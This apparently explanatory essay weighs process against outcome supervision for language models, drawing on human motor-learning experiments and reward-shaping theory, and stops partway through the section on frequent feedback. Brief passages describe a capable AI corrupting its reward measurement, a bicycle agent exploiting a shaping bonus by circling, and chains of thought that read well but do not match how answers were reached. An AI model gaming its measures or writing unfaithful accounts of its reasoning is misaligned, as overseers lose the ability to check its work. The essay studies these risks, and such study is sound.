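# Does Supervising Intermediate Steps Trade Capability for Legibility? Evidence from Human Motor Learning and Machine Learning

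## What does it mean to supervise steps, and why look at how people learn movements?

A teacher can respond to the result of an attempt or to the steps that led to it. One golf coach tells a beginner only whether the putt went in, while another ignores the ball and corrects the beginner's grip and stance. Developers face the same choice when they train a language model (an AI system that produces text) to solve mathematics problems. They can mark its final answer right or wrong, or mark each line of its working.

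Machine-learning researchers call feedback on the final result alone *outcome supervision*, and feedback on the intermediate steps *process supervision*. Someone who marks every step has to be able to follow it, so process supervision keeps the learner's method understandable to humans. But it may also limit the learner to methods the supervisor already knows. A golfer who sinks every putt with an unusual grip would get poor marks from a coach who looks only at grips, and might give up a good method as a result.

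### Prescribing steps and checking steps

The formal definitions come from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns more reward. Suppose an attempt has n steps, which earn rewards r₁ to rₙ. Process supervision reveals the reward for each step, while outcome supervision, as *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines it, reveals only their sum, once the attempt is over. Under outcome supervision, if a model makes a mistake on the third line of a ten-line solution and gets the wrong answer, the feedback shows only that the attempt failed. The mistake can be located only by comparing the attempt with many others. If the model still reaches the right answer, the feedback doesn't show the mistake at all.

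*The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes outcome supervision from process supervision by their labels. In both, the learner has the full record of what happened at each step, but process supervision adds a label for whether each step was valid. The paper also defines a middle regime with a label only at every k-th step, so outcome and process supervision are the ends of a scale.

These definitions cover two kinds of supervision, and the difference matters for the worry about method. With *prescribed steps*, the supervisor fixes the steps in advance and rewards the learner for reproducing them. With *step checking*, the learner chooses its own steps and the supervisor says only whether each one is valid. For example, a coach prescribes steps by teaching the one textbook grip, and checks them by letting the player choose a grip and objecting only to faults that would send the ball off line.

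*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), an early DeepMind comparison on language models, used both approaches on grade-school problems that came with human-written solutions. In one condition, the researchers trained a model to reproduce those solutions line by line, which is prescription. In another, the model wrote its own solutions and human annotators marked the first major mistake in each. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained false information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution from there without undoing it. The model could therefore solve a problem differently from the human solution without having a step marked as a mistake.

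In practice the line between checking steps and prescribing them is less sharp. The annotators had the human solution in front of them while they marked, and an unfamiliar route may well look worse beside a familiar one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study whose result favoured process supervision, asked people to label each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be reasonable as well as correct, and a valid step could be labelled neutral if it was a poor suggestion, so the labels partly reflect the labeller's taste. Step checking leaves a learner free to take an unfamiliar route only to the extent that the checker can recognise good steps along it. Even so, evidence that prescribed steps hold a learner back is weak evidence about step checking, and a good result for step checking does little to support prescription.

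Human marks are expensive, so developers usually train a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict the marks and then scores new work. An outcome reward model estimates whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model scores each step. Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. A solution with ten steps at 95 per cent each scores about 60 per cent, and one with a single step at 10 per cent can score no higher than 10 per cent.

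### Legible and faithful

A language model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Human markers read this text when they mark a model's steps. Two of its properties are easy to confuse. *Legibility* is how easily a human, or a weaker model, can follow and check it. *Faithfulness* is how closely it matches the process that produced the answer.

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a right answer reached through faulty reasoning. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two, and gave the right answer, 12. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, although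 a person checking each step would stop at the nonsensical ones.

Marking the lines does not show whether they are faithful. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the numerical activity of the network. A reader can check that line four follows from line three, but can't tell from reading alone whether the model used line three to get to line four. Similarly, a golfer may clearly describe a stroke that differs from the one they are making.

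### The argument for supervising process

The best-known case for process supervision is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. In what they call a process-based system, people break a task into parts that each make sense alone, and supervise the reasoning in each part. This is broader than marking lines of algebra. They compare it to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, without having watched similar telescopes succeed.

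They give two reasons for building AI this way. The first is that for some of the tasks where help would be most valuable, such as forecasting over decades or making policy, results arrive too late or cost too much to train on, while people can judge a piece of reasoning today. The second is safety. A training signal based on outcomes measures whether things look good, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. If each component instead has a role that people understand, and developers improve it only for how well it fills that role, the system should remain understandable as it grows. Stuhlmüller and Byun contrast this with MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. One of its parts looks like a model of the world, but training tunes all the parts together for the final score, so that part need not represent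 anything a person could interpret.

The same essay concedes that end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of a system at once to improve the final result, could almost always do better by any single measure. It adds that this soon destroys the separate meaning of the parts. It also grants that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and that end-to-end systems replaced them and performed much better. It leaves open which approach will prevail. One commenter asked why anyone running a process-based system would resist the strong pressure to optimise it for results. Another answered that a system tuned only for results on its training cases may misbehave on new ones, which gives the operator a direct reason for restraint.

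Uesato and colleagues suggest that steps are hard to supervise because the supervisor may not understand them well enough. A developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring the chips' power consumption and area, but supervising its steps would take detailed expert knowledge of chip design. They argue that human understanding has to improve, perhaps with help from AI, for process-based methods to compete in general.

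Ought argues its case without experimental evidence, and the history it cites on competitiveness mostly counts against that case. But that history is about engineers who built structure into their systems. It does not compare a learner given feedback on steps with an otherwise identical learner given feedback on results.

### Four claims inside one worry

"Supervising steps costs capability" can mean several things:

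1. Step supervision lowers final performance. The learner ends up worse at the task than it would have been with feedback on results alone. When the purpose of the supervision is to keep a model's reasoning readable, the performance given up is the *legibility tax*.
2. Step supervision makes skill fragile. The learner does well in ordinary conditions and breaks down under pressure or when conditions change. In people, the suspected mechanism is *reinvestment*: using consciously known rules to control a movement that had become automatic.
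3. Step supervision causes *lock-in*. The learner stays with a workable method because training makes a better one unrewarding or unlikely to be tried.
4. Step supervision yields accounts that are readable but unfaithful. The learner produces the steps the supervisor wants to see while something else does the work.

Any of these could hold without the others. A golfer might putt as well as anyone in practice but badly in a tournament, which would be fragility without a loss of ordinary performance. A model might show no legibility tax because its readable steps have nothing to do with how it gets its answers, and a supervisor who looked only at scores would count that as a success. They also require different evidence. Average scores can reveal a loss of final performance, but fragility appears only when conditions change. Demonstrating lock-in requires a task with a better method that some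 learners find and others miss. Testing faithfulness requires a measure of what the learner did that does not depend on the learner's own account.

### What experiments on movement offer

Motor learning is the study of how people acquire movements. Its researchers have long been able to randomly assign similar beginners to be told or not told how to act, then measure how well they do afterwards. The history of AI systems does not provide this kind of comparison. Researchers can also ask the learners what rules they think they are following. Golf suits this work because the ball lies still and its distance from the target gives a simple score. Barzyk and Gruber (2024), in *Motor learning in golf*, found 52 randomised trials, most of which tested novices on simple putts. Almost half had too few participants to detect the effects being studied.

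We can use a result about putting to form a hypothesis about language models, but golfers and neural networks differ, so only experiments on models can test whether the hypothesis is true.

The two coaches give what the field calls *knowledge of results*, which is feedback about the outcome, and *knowledge of performance*, which is feedback about the form of the movement. In an example from *The Role of Augmented Feedback on Motor Learning* (Moinuddin, Goel and Sethi, 2021), an instructor who tells a student that the shot went into the right rough gives knowledge of results, and one who says the backswing was too short gives knowledge of performance. Feedback on form can be prescriptive, telling learners what they should do, or descriptive, telling them what they did. In a trial protocol for people who run with heavy loads, *Effects of two neuromuscular training programs on running biomechanics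 with load carriage*, trainers begin with prescriptive feedback and move on to descriptive feedback so that participants start working out their own corrections. The two kinds roughly correspond to prescribed steps and step checking, though a description of a movement need not include a judgment of it.

Other terms describe what the learner comes to know. Kleynen, Braun and colleagues (2014), in *Using a Delphi Technique to Seek Consensus Regarding Definitions, Descriptions and Classification*, surveyed 49 researchers, therapists and coaches in repeated rounds to settle on definitions. Of the 44 who answered the second round, 95.5 per cent accepted that *explicit motor learning* generates facts and rules about the movement that the learner can put into words, and that it draws on working memory. For *implicit motor learning*, 88.6 per cent accepted that it happens without awareness and with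 little or no gain in such verbal knowledge. In *discovery learning* the learner has a goal and can see the results but gets no instruction on technique.

Experts disagree about whether discovery learning is implicit. Of those who classified it, about 45 per cent called it implicit and 24 per cent explicit, while most of the rest said both. Beginners left alone with a putter make up their own rules, and such strategies can account for much of what people learn. Tsay, Kim and colleagues, in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, report that when people learn to steer a cursor whose movements are mirror-reversed, over 90 per cent of the improvement can come from strategies they are able to describe. They also warn that "implicit" has different meanings in different fields. An experiment that withholds instruction therefore does not necessarily control what the learner knows.

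Motor-learning researchers are also wary of judging a training method by how people perform during training. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, collected cases in which the method with better practice scores led to worse scores later. In one, people tested themselves as they learned names. Those who repeated each test with no gap got about 95 per cent right during practice but only 33 per cent half an hour later. Those who met four or five other items between tests got about 43 per cent right during practice and still got 41 per cent half an hour later. Shea and Morgan found the same reversal with movements. People who practised three arm movements in blocks were faster throughout practice than those who practised them in random order, but slower ten days later.

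Researchers therefore wait and test again. A *retention test* repeats the task in the same conditions after a rest, usually of hours or days, and a *transfer test* changes the task or the conditions. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "learning" only for the relatively permanent changes that such tests detect. Delayed testing matters as much for feedback on results as for feedback on technique. In a putting study by Butki and Hoffman that Barzyk and Gruber describe, golfers who saw the result of every putt did better during practice than golfers who learned the result only half the time, but they did worse on the retention test.

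## When can rewarding steps change which method is learned?

A learner driven by reward tends towards whatever earns the most reward on average. We can therefore settle part of the worry about lock-in before running any experiment by calculating which of two methods earns more under a given scheme.

### When a bonus reverses the ranking

Suppose a learner can solve a problem using either of two four-step methods. The familiar method succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the unfamiliar one 95 per cent. The supervisor's list of approved steps includes all four steps of the familiar method but only one of the unfamiliar method. A success earns 1 point and a failure earns nothing.

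Under outcome supervision, the familiar method earns 0.80 on average and the unfamiliar one earns 0.95, so a learner that finds the method with the highest reward ends up with the better one. If the supervisor adds a bonus b for every approved step, the familiar method earns 0.80 + 4b and the unfamiliar one earns 0.95 + b. The familiar method then earns more whenever b is above 0.05. With a bonus of 0.10, for example, the totals are 1.20 and 1.05. More training won't help, because a more capable learner is more likely to find the method with the highest total reward.

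Whether prescribing steps causes lock-in therefore depends on whether the bonuses outweigh the difference in quality between the methods. A supervisor who has never seen the better method doesn't know how large that difference is.

With step checking, the supervisor gives a bonus of b for every valid step, whether or not it is on a list. If all four steps of each method are valid, the totals are 0.80 + 4b and 0.95 + 4b, so the unfamiliar method stays 0.15 ahead however large the bonus is.

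This assumes that the checker recognises unfamiliar steps as valid. If the checker accepts only a fraction q of them, the unfamiliar method earns 0.95 + 4qb, and the familiar method earns more when the bonus b exceeds 0.0375/(1 − q). If the checker accepts nine in ten, the bonus can be as large as 0.375 before this happens. If the checker accepts only one in four, the threshold is 0.05, the same as with the approved list, so the checker is in effect prescribing steps.

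If the bonuses are added together, longer solutions earn more, even with a perfect checker. A learner that spreads the familiar method over eight valid steps earns 0.80 + 8b, compared with 0.95 + 4b for the other method, so the familiar method earns more once b is above 0.0375. The usual fix is to combine the step scores into a single number and give one bonus based on it. Developers can use the product of the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, or the minimum. If every valid step scores 1, both give 1 for a fully valid solution of any length.

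Real scores are estimates, though, so the two repairs can give different results. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.66 for eight steps and 0.81 for four, so the product favours shorter solutions. The minimum is 0.95 for both, but it depends only on the weakest step. Neither repair fixes the problem with the approved list. Unapproved steps score 0, so the unfamiliar method gets no bonus, and the familiar one earns more reward once b exceeds 0.15.

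### The bicycle that rode in circles

Bonuses can also go wrong when a learner can undo a step and repeat it. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent, a program that learns by acting, to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

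Klassen reduces the problem to a line of places leading to a goal worth 100 points, where the agent loses 1 point per move. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. Moving forward now earns 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the agent gains a point every two moves by shuffling back and forth. If it does this forever, its total will eventually exceed any finite reward for reaching the goal.

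The remedy is to charge as much for losing ground as the agent earns for gaining it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this a general form, known as potential-based reward shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, meaning every situation the learner can be in. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds this to its reward:

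γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, the added term is the change in potential. In Klassen's example the potential rises by 3 with each place, so a move back now loses 4 points. Going forward and then back loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

Over a whole attempt, the added terms telescope: almost everything in the sum cancels. With γ = 1 and states s₀ to s_T, they are

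[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. With discounting, the total becomes γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, the total is just −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every method gets the same adjustment, so the best one stays best. The best action at each decision also stays the same, because shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s).

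In the worked example, let the potential rise by b with each approved step. The familiar method gains 4b along the way and loses 4b when the attempt ends and the potential returns to zero. The unfamiliar method gains and then loses b. Their average rewards are therefore 0.80 and 0.95 again, for any b. If a developer rewards the increases but leaves out the final deduction, the result is the same as the original bonus.

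Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy (a rule for choosing actions) earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the task. In the example, we could tell that a bonus of 0.04 was safe only because we knew the methods differed by 0.15. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

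Shaping of this kind still affects learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner makes the same updates whether the potential is used for shaping or to set its initial estimates of each action's value. So the supervisor's preference for familiar steps works like a first guess that steers early attempts but can change with experience.

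According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee and could in principle change the best policy. This is some evidence that a biased reward can still produce good behaviour, though those robots may have missed better methods.

### Why give feedback on steps at all?

Rewarding only results doesn't change how methods rank, but it can make learning very slow. Suppose a task consists of ten choices between two options, and the learner succeeds only if all ten are right. A learner that guesses blindly succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, because there are 2¹⁰ possible combinations. If it gets feedback after each choice and guesses again when wrong, it needs an average of two guesses per choice, or about 20 in total. With twenty choices, it needs about 40 single guesses with this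 feedback, compared with about a million complete attempts without it.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions deserve credit or blame for a result. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, Randløv (1998) gives the example of an agent that turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and falls over. It is hard to say which turns caused the fall and which helped.

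Yet the agent in Randløv's article learned to balance with no feedback except a penalty for falling, after about 500 falls on average. The learning algorithm kept a fading record of recent choices and assigned more of the blame to the latest ones. Randløv also points out that the trainer only has to specify which states are good or bad and need not know the right action in any of them, so an agent can learn to solve problems that people don't know how to solve.

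The ten-choice task is much harder because a failed attempt provides so little information. *The Critical Horizon* explains that a learner that sees only outcomes can judge a step only by how the results differ when the step is right and when it is wrong. If the learner guesses at random, attempts that begin with the right first choice succeed once in 512 times and those that begin with the wrong one never succeed, so the learner would need hundreds of attempts to notice the difference. With a score out of ten, which is still feedback on the outcome alone, the learner could change one choice at a time, keep the changes that raised the score, and finish after about a dozen attempts.

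### How good are outcome data?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, under certain conditions, data with only a total reward for each attempt are statistically about as good as data with a reward for every step. A learner given only total rewards may need more data, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps but not exponentially.

The method splits the data in half. On one half, it fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the recorded totals. It then uses them to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, where any algorithm designed for step rewards can then be trained. In the score-out-of-ten version of the task, this means working out from many scored attempts which choices earn a point.

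The fit might overrate one step and underrate another so that the errors cancel and the totals still match. The proof deals with this by assuming that what happens after a given state depends only on that state, not on how the learner got there (the Markov property). If many attempts pass through the same state by different routes and then continue in different ways, the endings can't all offset an error in the early steps, so it will show up in some of the totals.

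The theorem bounds the error in the estimated average reward of a policy by a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the chance that the bound fails. The bound applies only if the data already exist and the true reward function is among the candidates. For a given accuracy, the number of attempts it requires grows with the cube of H, so ten steps require 1,000 times as many as one step, although the bound may overstate the number needed.

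C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the policy we want to evaluate takes an action in a state to how often that happens in the data. In the ten-choice task with a score out of ten, the state is just the position in the sequence. Random guesses are right half the time at each position, so C is 2. If success is all or nothing, the state also has to record whether every earlier choice was right. Random guesses get all ten choices right only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so C is 1,024. The theorem is therefore consistent with the large advantage of step feedback in that task.

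This is the main limitation for language models. When each word or word fragment counts as an action, the state is the whole text so far, so different attempts rarely share a state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then essentially means coverage of entire attempts. Their result is most useful for tasks such as robot control, where many routes pass through the same states.

The theorem also has limited bearing on lock-in. Its step rewards add up to the outcome reward, so revealing them can't change which method is best. The theorem does not cover a bonus for approved steps, which is added to the outcome reward.

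The same paper examines step rewards derived from outcomes. Developers stop a solution partway, let a model finish it many times and count how often it succeeds. They can then reward a step by the chance of success after it (the *Q-function*) or by how much the step changed that chance (the *advantage function*). Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage preserves the best policy, while the Q-function may not. In the worked example, suppose the chance of success is 0.80 throughout an eight-step familiar solution and 0.95 throughout a four-step unfamiliar one. Adding up the chances gives 6.4 and 3.8, so the familiar method earns more reward even though it succeeds less often. When the changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final chance minus the initial one. If the initial chance was 0.50, the totals are 0.30 and 0.45 on average, which preserves the 0.15 gap between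 the methods' chances of success. Rewarding these changes amounts to potential-based shaping with the estimated chance of success as the potential.

According to Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, step labels reduce the number of examples needed to train a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. For chains of n steps, the reduction is a factor of about n/ln n, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This applies when different models can reach the same answers by different steps. Guo argues that the result is compatible with the earlier theorem, correctly noting that a factor of n/ln n fits within the theorem's allowance for powers of the number of steps and that training a verifier is a different problem from learning a policy.

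The derivation of the 6.7-fold saving is less convincing. With T training examples, the theorem gives an upper limit on error with step labels proportional to n·ln(T/n)/T, and a lower limit without them proportional to n·ln(T)/T. For 20 steps and 100,000 examples, these differ by a factor of about 1.35, so they do not on their own imply a 6.7-fold saving. Guo measured a 4.8-fold saving on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the formula predicted 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for mislabelled steps. This supports a real but moderate advantage for chains of about 14 steps, but it can't show how the advantage grows with length.

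Outcome training may also teach a model about unlabelled steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether some reasoning succeeds. If the validity of the steps largely determines the result, the model can predict accurately only if its thoughts contain information about the steps. The argument is weaker when the model can predict the result from a shortcut, or when the result depends only loosely on the steps, as in the face-mask problem that a model answered correctly with nonsensical reasoning.

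### A better method that the learner never tries

Coverage also affects lock-in, because a learner can miss the better method even when the reward is unbiased. Suppose the learner in the two-method example is rewarded only for success. If it tries the unfamiliar method once in 10,000 attempts on average, a training run of 1,000 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of never including that method, in which case its 95 per cent success rate has no effect on what is learned.

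Trying the better method once may not be enough either. Suppose a learner tries each method once and then always uses the one with the higher average. There is a 4 per cent chance (0.80 × 0.05) that the familiar method succeeds on its trial and the unfamiliar one fails. The learner then never returns to the unfamiliar method, even though it is better, because its average stays at zero and the familiar method's average can't fall that low.

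The need for practice makes this worse. Suppose the unfamiliar method starts at 40 per cent and reaches 95 per cent only after long practice. A learner that compares current results will go back to the familiar method, which already gives it 80 per cent. Rewards for progress can cause the same problem. *Keeping Your Distance* notes that rewarding an agent simply for being closer to its goal often fails because learning gets stuck in local optima, where every small change makes things worse. For example, a robot may have to move away from its goal first to get around a wall.

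Lock-in therefore has two sources, a biased reward and missing exploration. Cutting the bonus below 0.05 removes the bias but doesn't make the learner try anything new. If the learner is made to try the unfamiliar method while the bonus stays at 0.10, it will drift back to the familiar one. To tell the two sources apart, an experimenter can train the learner in the better method until it is proficient, leave the reward unchanged, and see whether it keeps using that method. The same test would distinguish a golfer who gave up an odd grip because the coach disapproved from one who never thought of it.

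Step feedback can make exploration better or worse. A list of approved steps draws early attempts towards the familiar method, but a checker who recognises valid steps in an unfamiliar method can give the learner a reason to try that method again. If the learner gets three steps of the unfamiliar method right and the fourth wrong, it earns 3b from this checker and nothing under outcome supervision.

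## Do people learn a movement better when they are told how to do it?

Coaches tend to act as if people learn a movement better when told how to do it. Porter, Wu and Partridge found that 84.6 per cent of elite track and field coaches gave instructions about body or limb movements (cited in Coker, 2019).

In experiments on this question, beginners can usually see how each attempt turned out, whether or not they are given instructions. The experiments therefore compare practice guided by results with the same practice plus advice on technique. Such advice is milder than the approved steps in the two-method example, because learners get no bonus for following it. A learner who happens to find a better technique can keep using it.

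### Instruction and discovery

A ski simulator is a platform on wheels that slides from side to side along curved rails, against the pull of elastic bands. The learner stands on it and tries to swing it as a slalom skier would. Wulf and Weigelt (1997) told some learners what to do with their bodies and gave others no instructions. Shea and Wulf (1999) report that the instructed learners learned the task less well.

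Shea and Wulf mention this alongside Schmidt's suggestion that golfers buy a golf book for any opponent who regularly beats them, since thinking about the swing should disrupt it. That advice is about disrupting a swing that already works, whereas the instructions on the ski simulator interfered with learning the skill.

Hodges and Lee (1999), in *The role of augmented information prior to learning*, found less simple results with a two-handed task. When people move both hands rhythmically, they easily fall into moving them symmetrically (in-phase) or alternately (anti-phase). Other patterns take practice. For example, *Attention focusing instructions and coordination bias* (Hodges and Franks, 2000) used a pattern in which one arm has to stay a quarter of a cycle ahead of the other. A learner attempting a pattern like this keeps slipping back into one of the easy ones.

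Hodges and Lee gave one group specific instructions on how to coordinate their hands and a second group general instructions. A third group got no instructions, and a fourth got none and had to do another task at the same time. The group with specific instructions and the group with neither instructions nor a second task were the most accurate, both in practice and on the retention test. Specific instructions therefore neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt accuracy, and general instructions were worse than none.

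The two best groups differed only when the researchers added a second task that demanded attention, so a supervisor who tested people without it would have rated the two kinds of training equal. With the second task, the learners with specific instructions got worse and fell back into the anti-phase pattern, while those who had found the movement for themselves did not.

Sometimes, though, learners left alone don't find a new technique. In *Demonstration as a rate enhancer to changes in coordination*, 16 male novices threw a ball at a target as fast as they could with an unfamiliar backhanded pitch. Those who watched a model immediately changed their technique to resemble the model's, and their ball speed changed too. Those who saw no model changed neither their technique nor their ball speed during practice. This is a human case of the exploration problem, in which a learner never tries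 a method and so can't learn from its results. But the group that watched the model stopped changing after the first adjustment, so the demonstration gave them a solution without prompting them to look for a better one.

### Attention to the body and attention to the effect

Gabriele Wulf attributed the ski-simulator result to instructions that directed attention to the wrong place. Learners with an *internal focus* concentrate on the body, such as the arms during a golf swing, while those with an *external focus* concentrate on the effect of the movement, such as the motion of the club or the flight of the ball.

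Wulf and two colleagues tested this in 1998. In their first experiment, some learners on the ski simulator were told to concentrate on their feet and others on the wheels of the platform, which were directly beneath their feet. In the second, people balancing on an unstable platform were told to concentrate either on their feet or on markers in front of them. In both experiments, the people who concentrated on the wheels or markers (an external focus) learned the task better. Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues (2021) recount in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* that many researchers were surprised that such a small change of wording had this effect.

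A coach who tells a learner to "watch the club" is encouraging an external focus, but is still supervising technique rather than giving feedback on results. These experiments mostly compare two ways of wording advice, so even a large advantage for external focus would not show that learners do better without advice.

The usual explanation is the *constrained action hypothesis*. As Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe it in *Beyond the pooled mean*, an external focus leaves automatic control undisturbed, while an internal focus makes people monitor their movements consciously, which disrupts their coordination. *Conscious control is associated with freezing of mechanical degrees of freedom* offers some physical evidence of this interference, citing a finding by Lee, Chow and colleagues that technical instructions make the joints move less freely. But stiff joints are common in beginners anyway,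 so stiffness alone doesn't show that instruction has done harm.

*The engaged action hypothesis (2026)* proposes that an external focus helps because it keeps people's minds on the task and gets them to use the relevant muscles together. The older account holds instead that internal advice does harm.

A group that receives no advice could help show whether external-focus advice improves performance or internal-focus advice harms it. Chua and colleagues say that in most studies with such a group, it did about as well as the internal-focus group, and both did worse than the external-focus group. So external advice seems to help, rather than internal advice doing harm. But the few researchers who asked uninstructed people what they had been thinking about found that many had concentrated on their bodies anyway, or on a mixture of things, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test either account.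 It matters more for the question of whether supervision lowers performance. If people given body-focused advice perform about as well as they would have without it, the advice wastes the coach's time but doesn't make them perform worse.

### How much of the effect is real?

Chua and colleagues, including Wulf, combined the results of the experiments in a meta-analysis. They measured the advantage of external over internal focus with Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). Their 73 studies of immediate performance had 1,824 participants, and their 40 studies of learning had 1,274. The learning studies usually tested people at least a day after practice, with no reminders about focus. The advantage was small for immediate performance and moderate for learning. It did not vary reliably with age, health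 or skill.

McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus* and found that the average advantage almost disappeared once they corrected for selective publication. The table gives both sets of estimates. Positive numbers favour an external focus. In the last row, they favour an external focus further from the body, such as the target instead of the dart.

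| Measure | Chua and colleagues: g (95% confidence interval) | McKay and colleagues: g (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate performance | 0.26 (0.22 to 0.31) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| Retention | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.74) | 0.15 (−0.17 to 0.74) |
| Transfer | 0.58 (0.33 to 0.84) | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.62) |
| Efficiency of muscle activity | 0.83 (0.45 to 1.21) | 0.06 (−0.35 to 0.69) |
| Distant over near external focus | 0.22 (0.02 to 0.43) | −0.01 (−0.38 to 0.30) |

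Selective publication can inflate an average this much. The learning studies averaged 32 participants, or 16 in each of two groups. With groups of that size, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.72 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.15, only about 7 per cent of such studies would reach significance, and all of those would report an effect that was several times too large or in the wrong direction. If journals published mainly the significant results, most published studies would report large benefits.

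Chua and colleagues did consider reporting bias. They set aside every significant result in favour of external focus, averaged the rest, and still found an advantage for external focus. They concluded that no amount of reporting bias could account for the effect. McKay and colleagues reply that this method works only if the remaining results were all equally likely to be published. Researchers may be more willing to publish a result that narrowly misses significance in the expected direction than one in the opposite direction, which would bias the remaining studies too.

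McKay and colleagues therefore fitted 36 statistical models, some with no reporting bias and others with various forms of it, and gave more weight to the models that fitted the data better. The data on immediate performance were nearly six times as probable if external focus had no average effect as if it had one. The evidence of publication bias was overwhelming for immediate performance and moderate for retention and transfer. None of the original researchers had preregistered their studies by publicly committing to a method and a main measure before collecting data.

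The case against a retention benefit is much weaker than the case against a performance benefit. The retention data were only 1.3 times as probable under no effect as under an effect, which is almost no evidence either way, and the interval reaches 0.74, so it includes Chua and colleagues' estimate. The figure of 0.15 averages models that assume no effect with models that allow one, and the published numbers imply that the estimate from the models that allow an effect is about 0.35. McKay and colleagues' results therefore leave open whether external focus improves learning on average.

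The studies' results also vary more than chance would explain. If the true effects on retention follow a bell curve with the average and spread that McKay and colleagues estimate (0.15 and 0.65), an internal focus would be better in about four situations out of ten. *The effectiveness of different attentional foci* summarises a golf chipping experiment with 79 novices in which the advantage of an external focus disappeared within a day. Over 80 practice shots, those who concentrated on the clubface had an average score of 56.3 and those who concentrated on their arms 61.2, where lower is better. A day later, the scores were 62.3 and 61.6.

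In a September 2026 analysis of 200 effect sizes, Zeng and colleagues measured how much results against external focus offset results in its favour. They compared the ordinary average effect with the average size of the effects ignoring their signs, which would be equal if every study pointed the same way. The ordinary average was lower by 13.5 per cent for immediate performance, 20.5 per cent for retention and 36.4 per cent for transfer. Every pooled average favoured external focus, but the range of effects to expect in a new study always included zero.

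They also calculated how much the evidence would have to change before an external focus stopped being the better recommendation, and found that it would take a larger change than one standard correction for publication bias makes. This adds little support for the older estimates, because the correction was trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results look symmetrical, whereas the models of McKay and colleagues removed nearly all of the performance effect.

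Other recent work is inconclusive. *The farther, the better?* pooled 11 studies and found a benefit of 0.59 for a distant external focus over an internal one, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.05. Its test for publication bias was not significant, but such tests easily miss bias in so few studies. *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance* found no significant difference between external and internal focus in athletes, based on only four studies. In *A proximal external focus does not benefit skilled skiers (2024)*, young slalom racers were no faster with an external focus than with an internal focus or the control instructions.

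Before this dispute began, Wulf (2016) argued in *An external focus of attention is a condition sine qua non* that studies of many tasks and measures had consistently found benefits from an external focus. That consistency is less persuasive now, because selective publication would also produce it.

### Does frequent feedback create dependence?

Another long-standing idea is that learners can come to rely on frequent feedback. Salmoni and colleagues published this *guidance hypothesis* in 1984. Suppose a coach tells a golfer after every putt how far the ball ran past the hole. The golfer can correct the next putt without learning to judge the stroke, and may then struggle when the coach leaves. If the hypothesis is right, feedback on every attempt should improve performance during practice but make it worse later, compared with occasional feedback.

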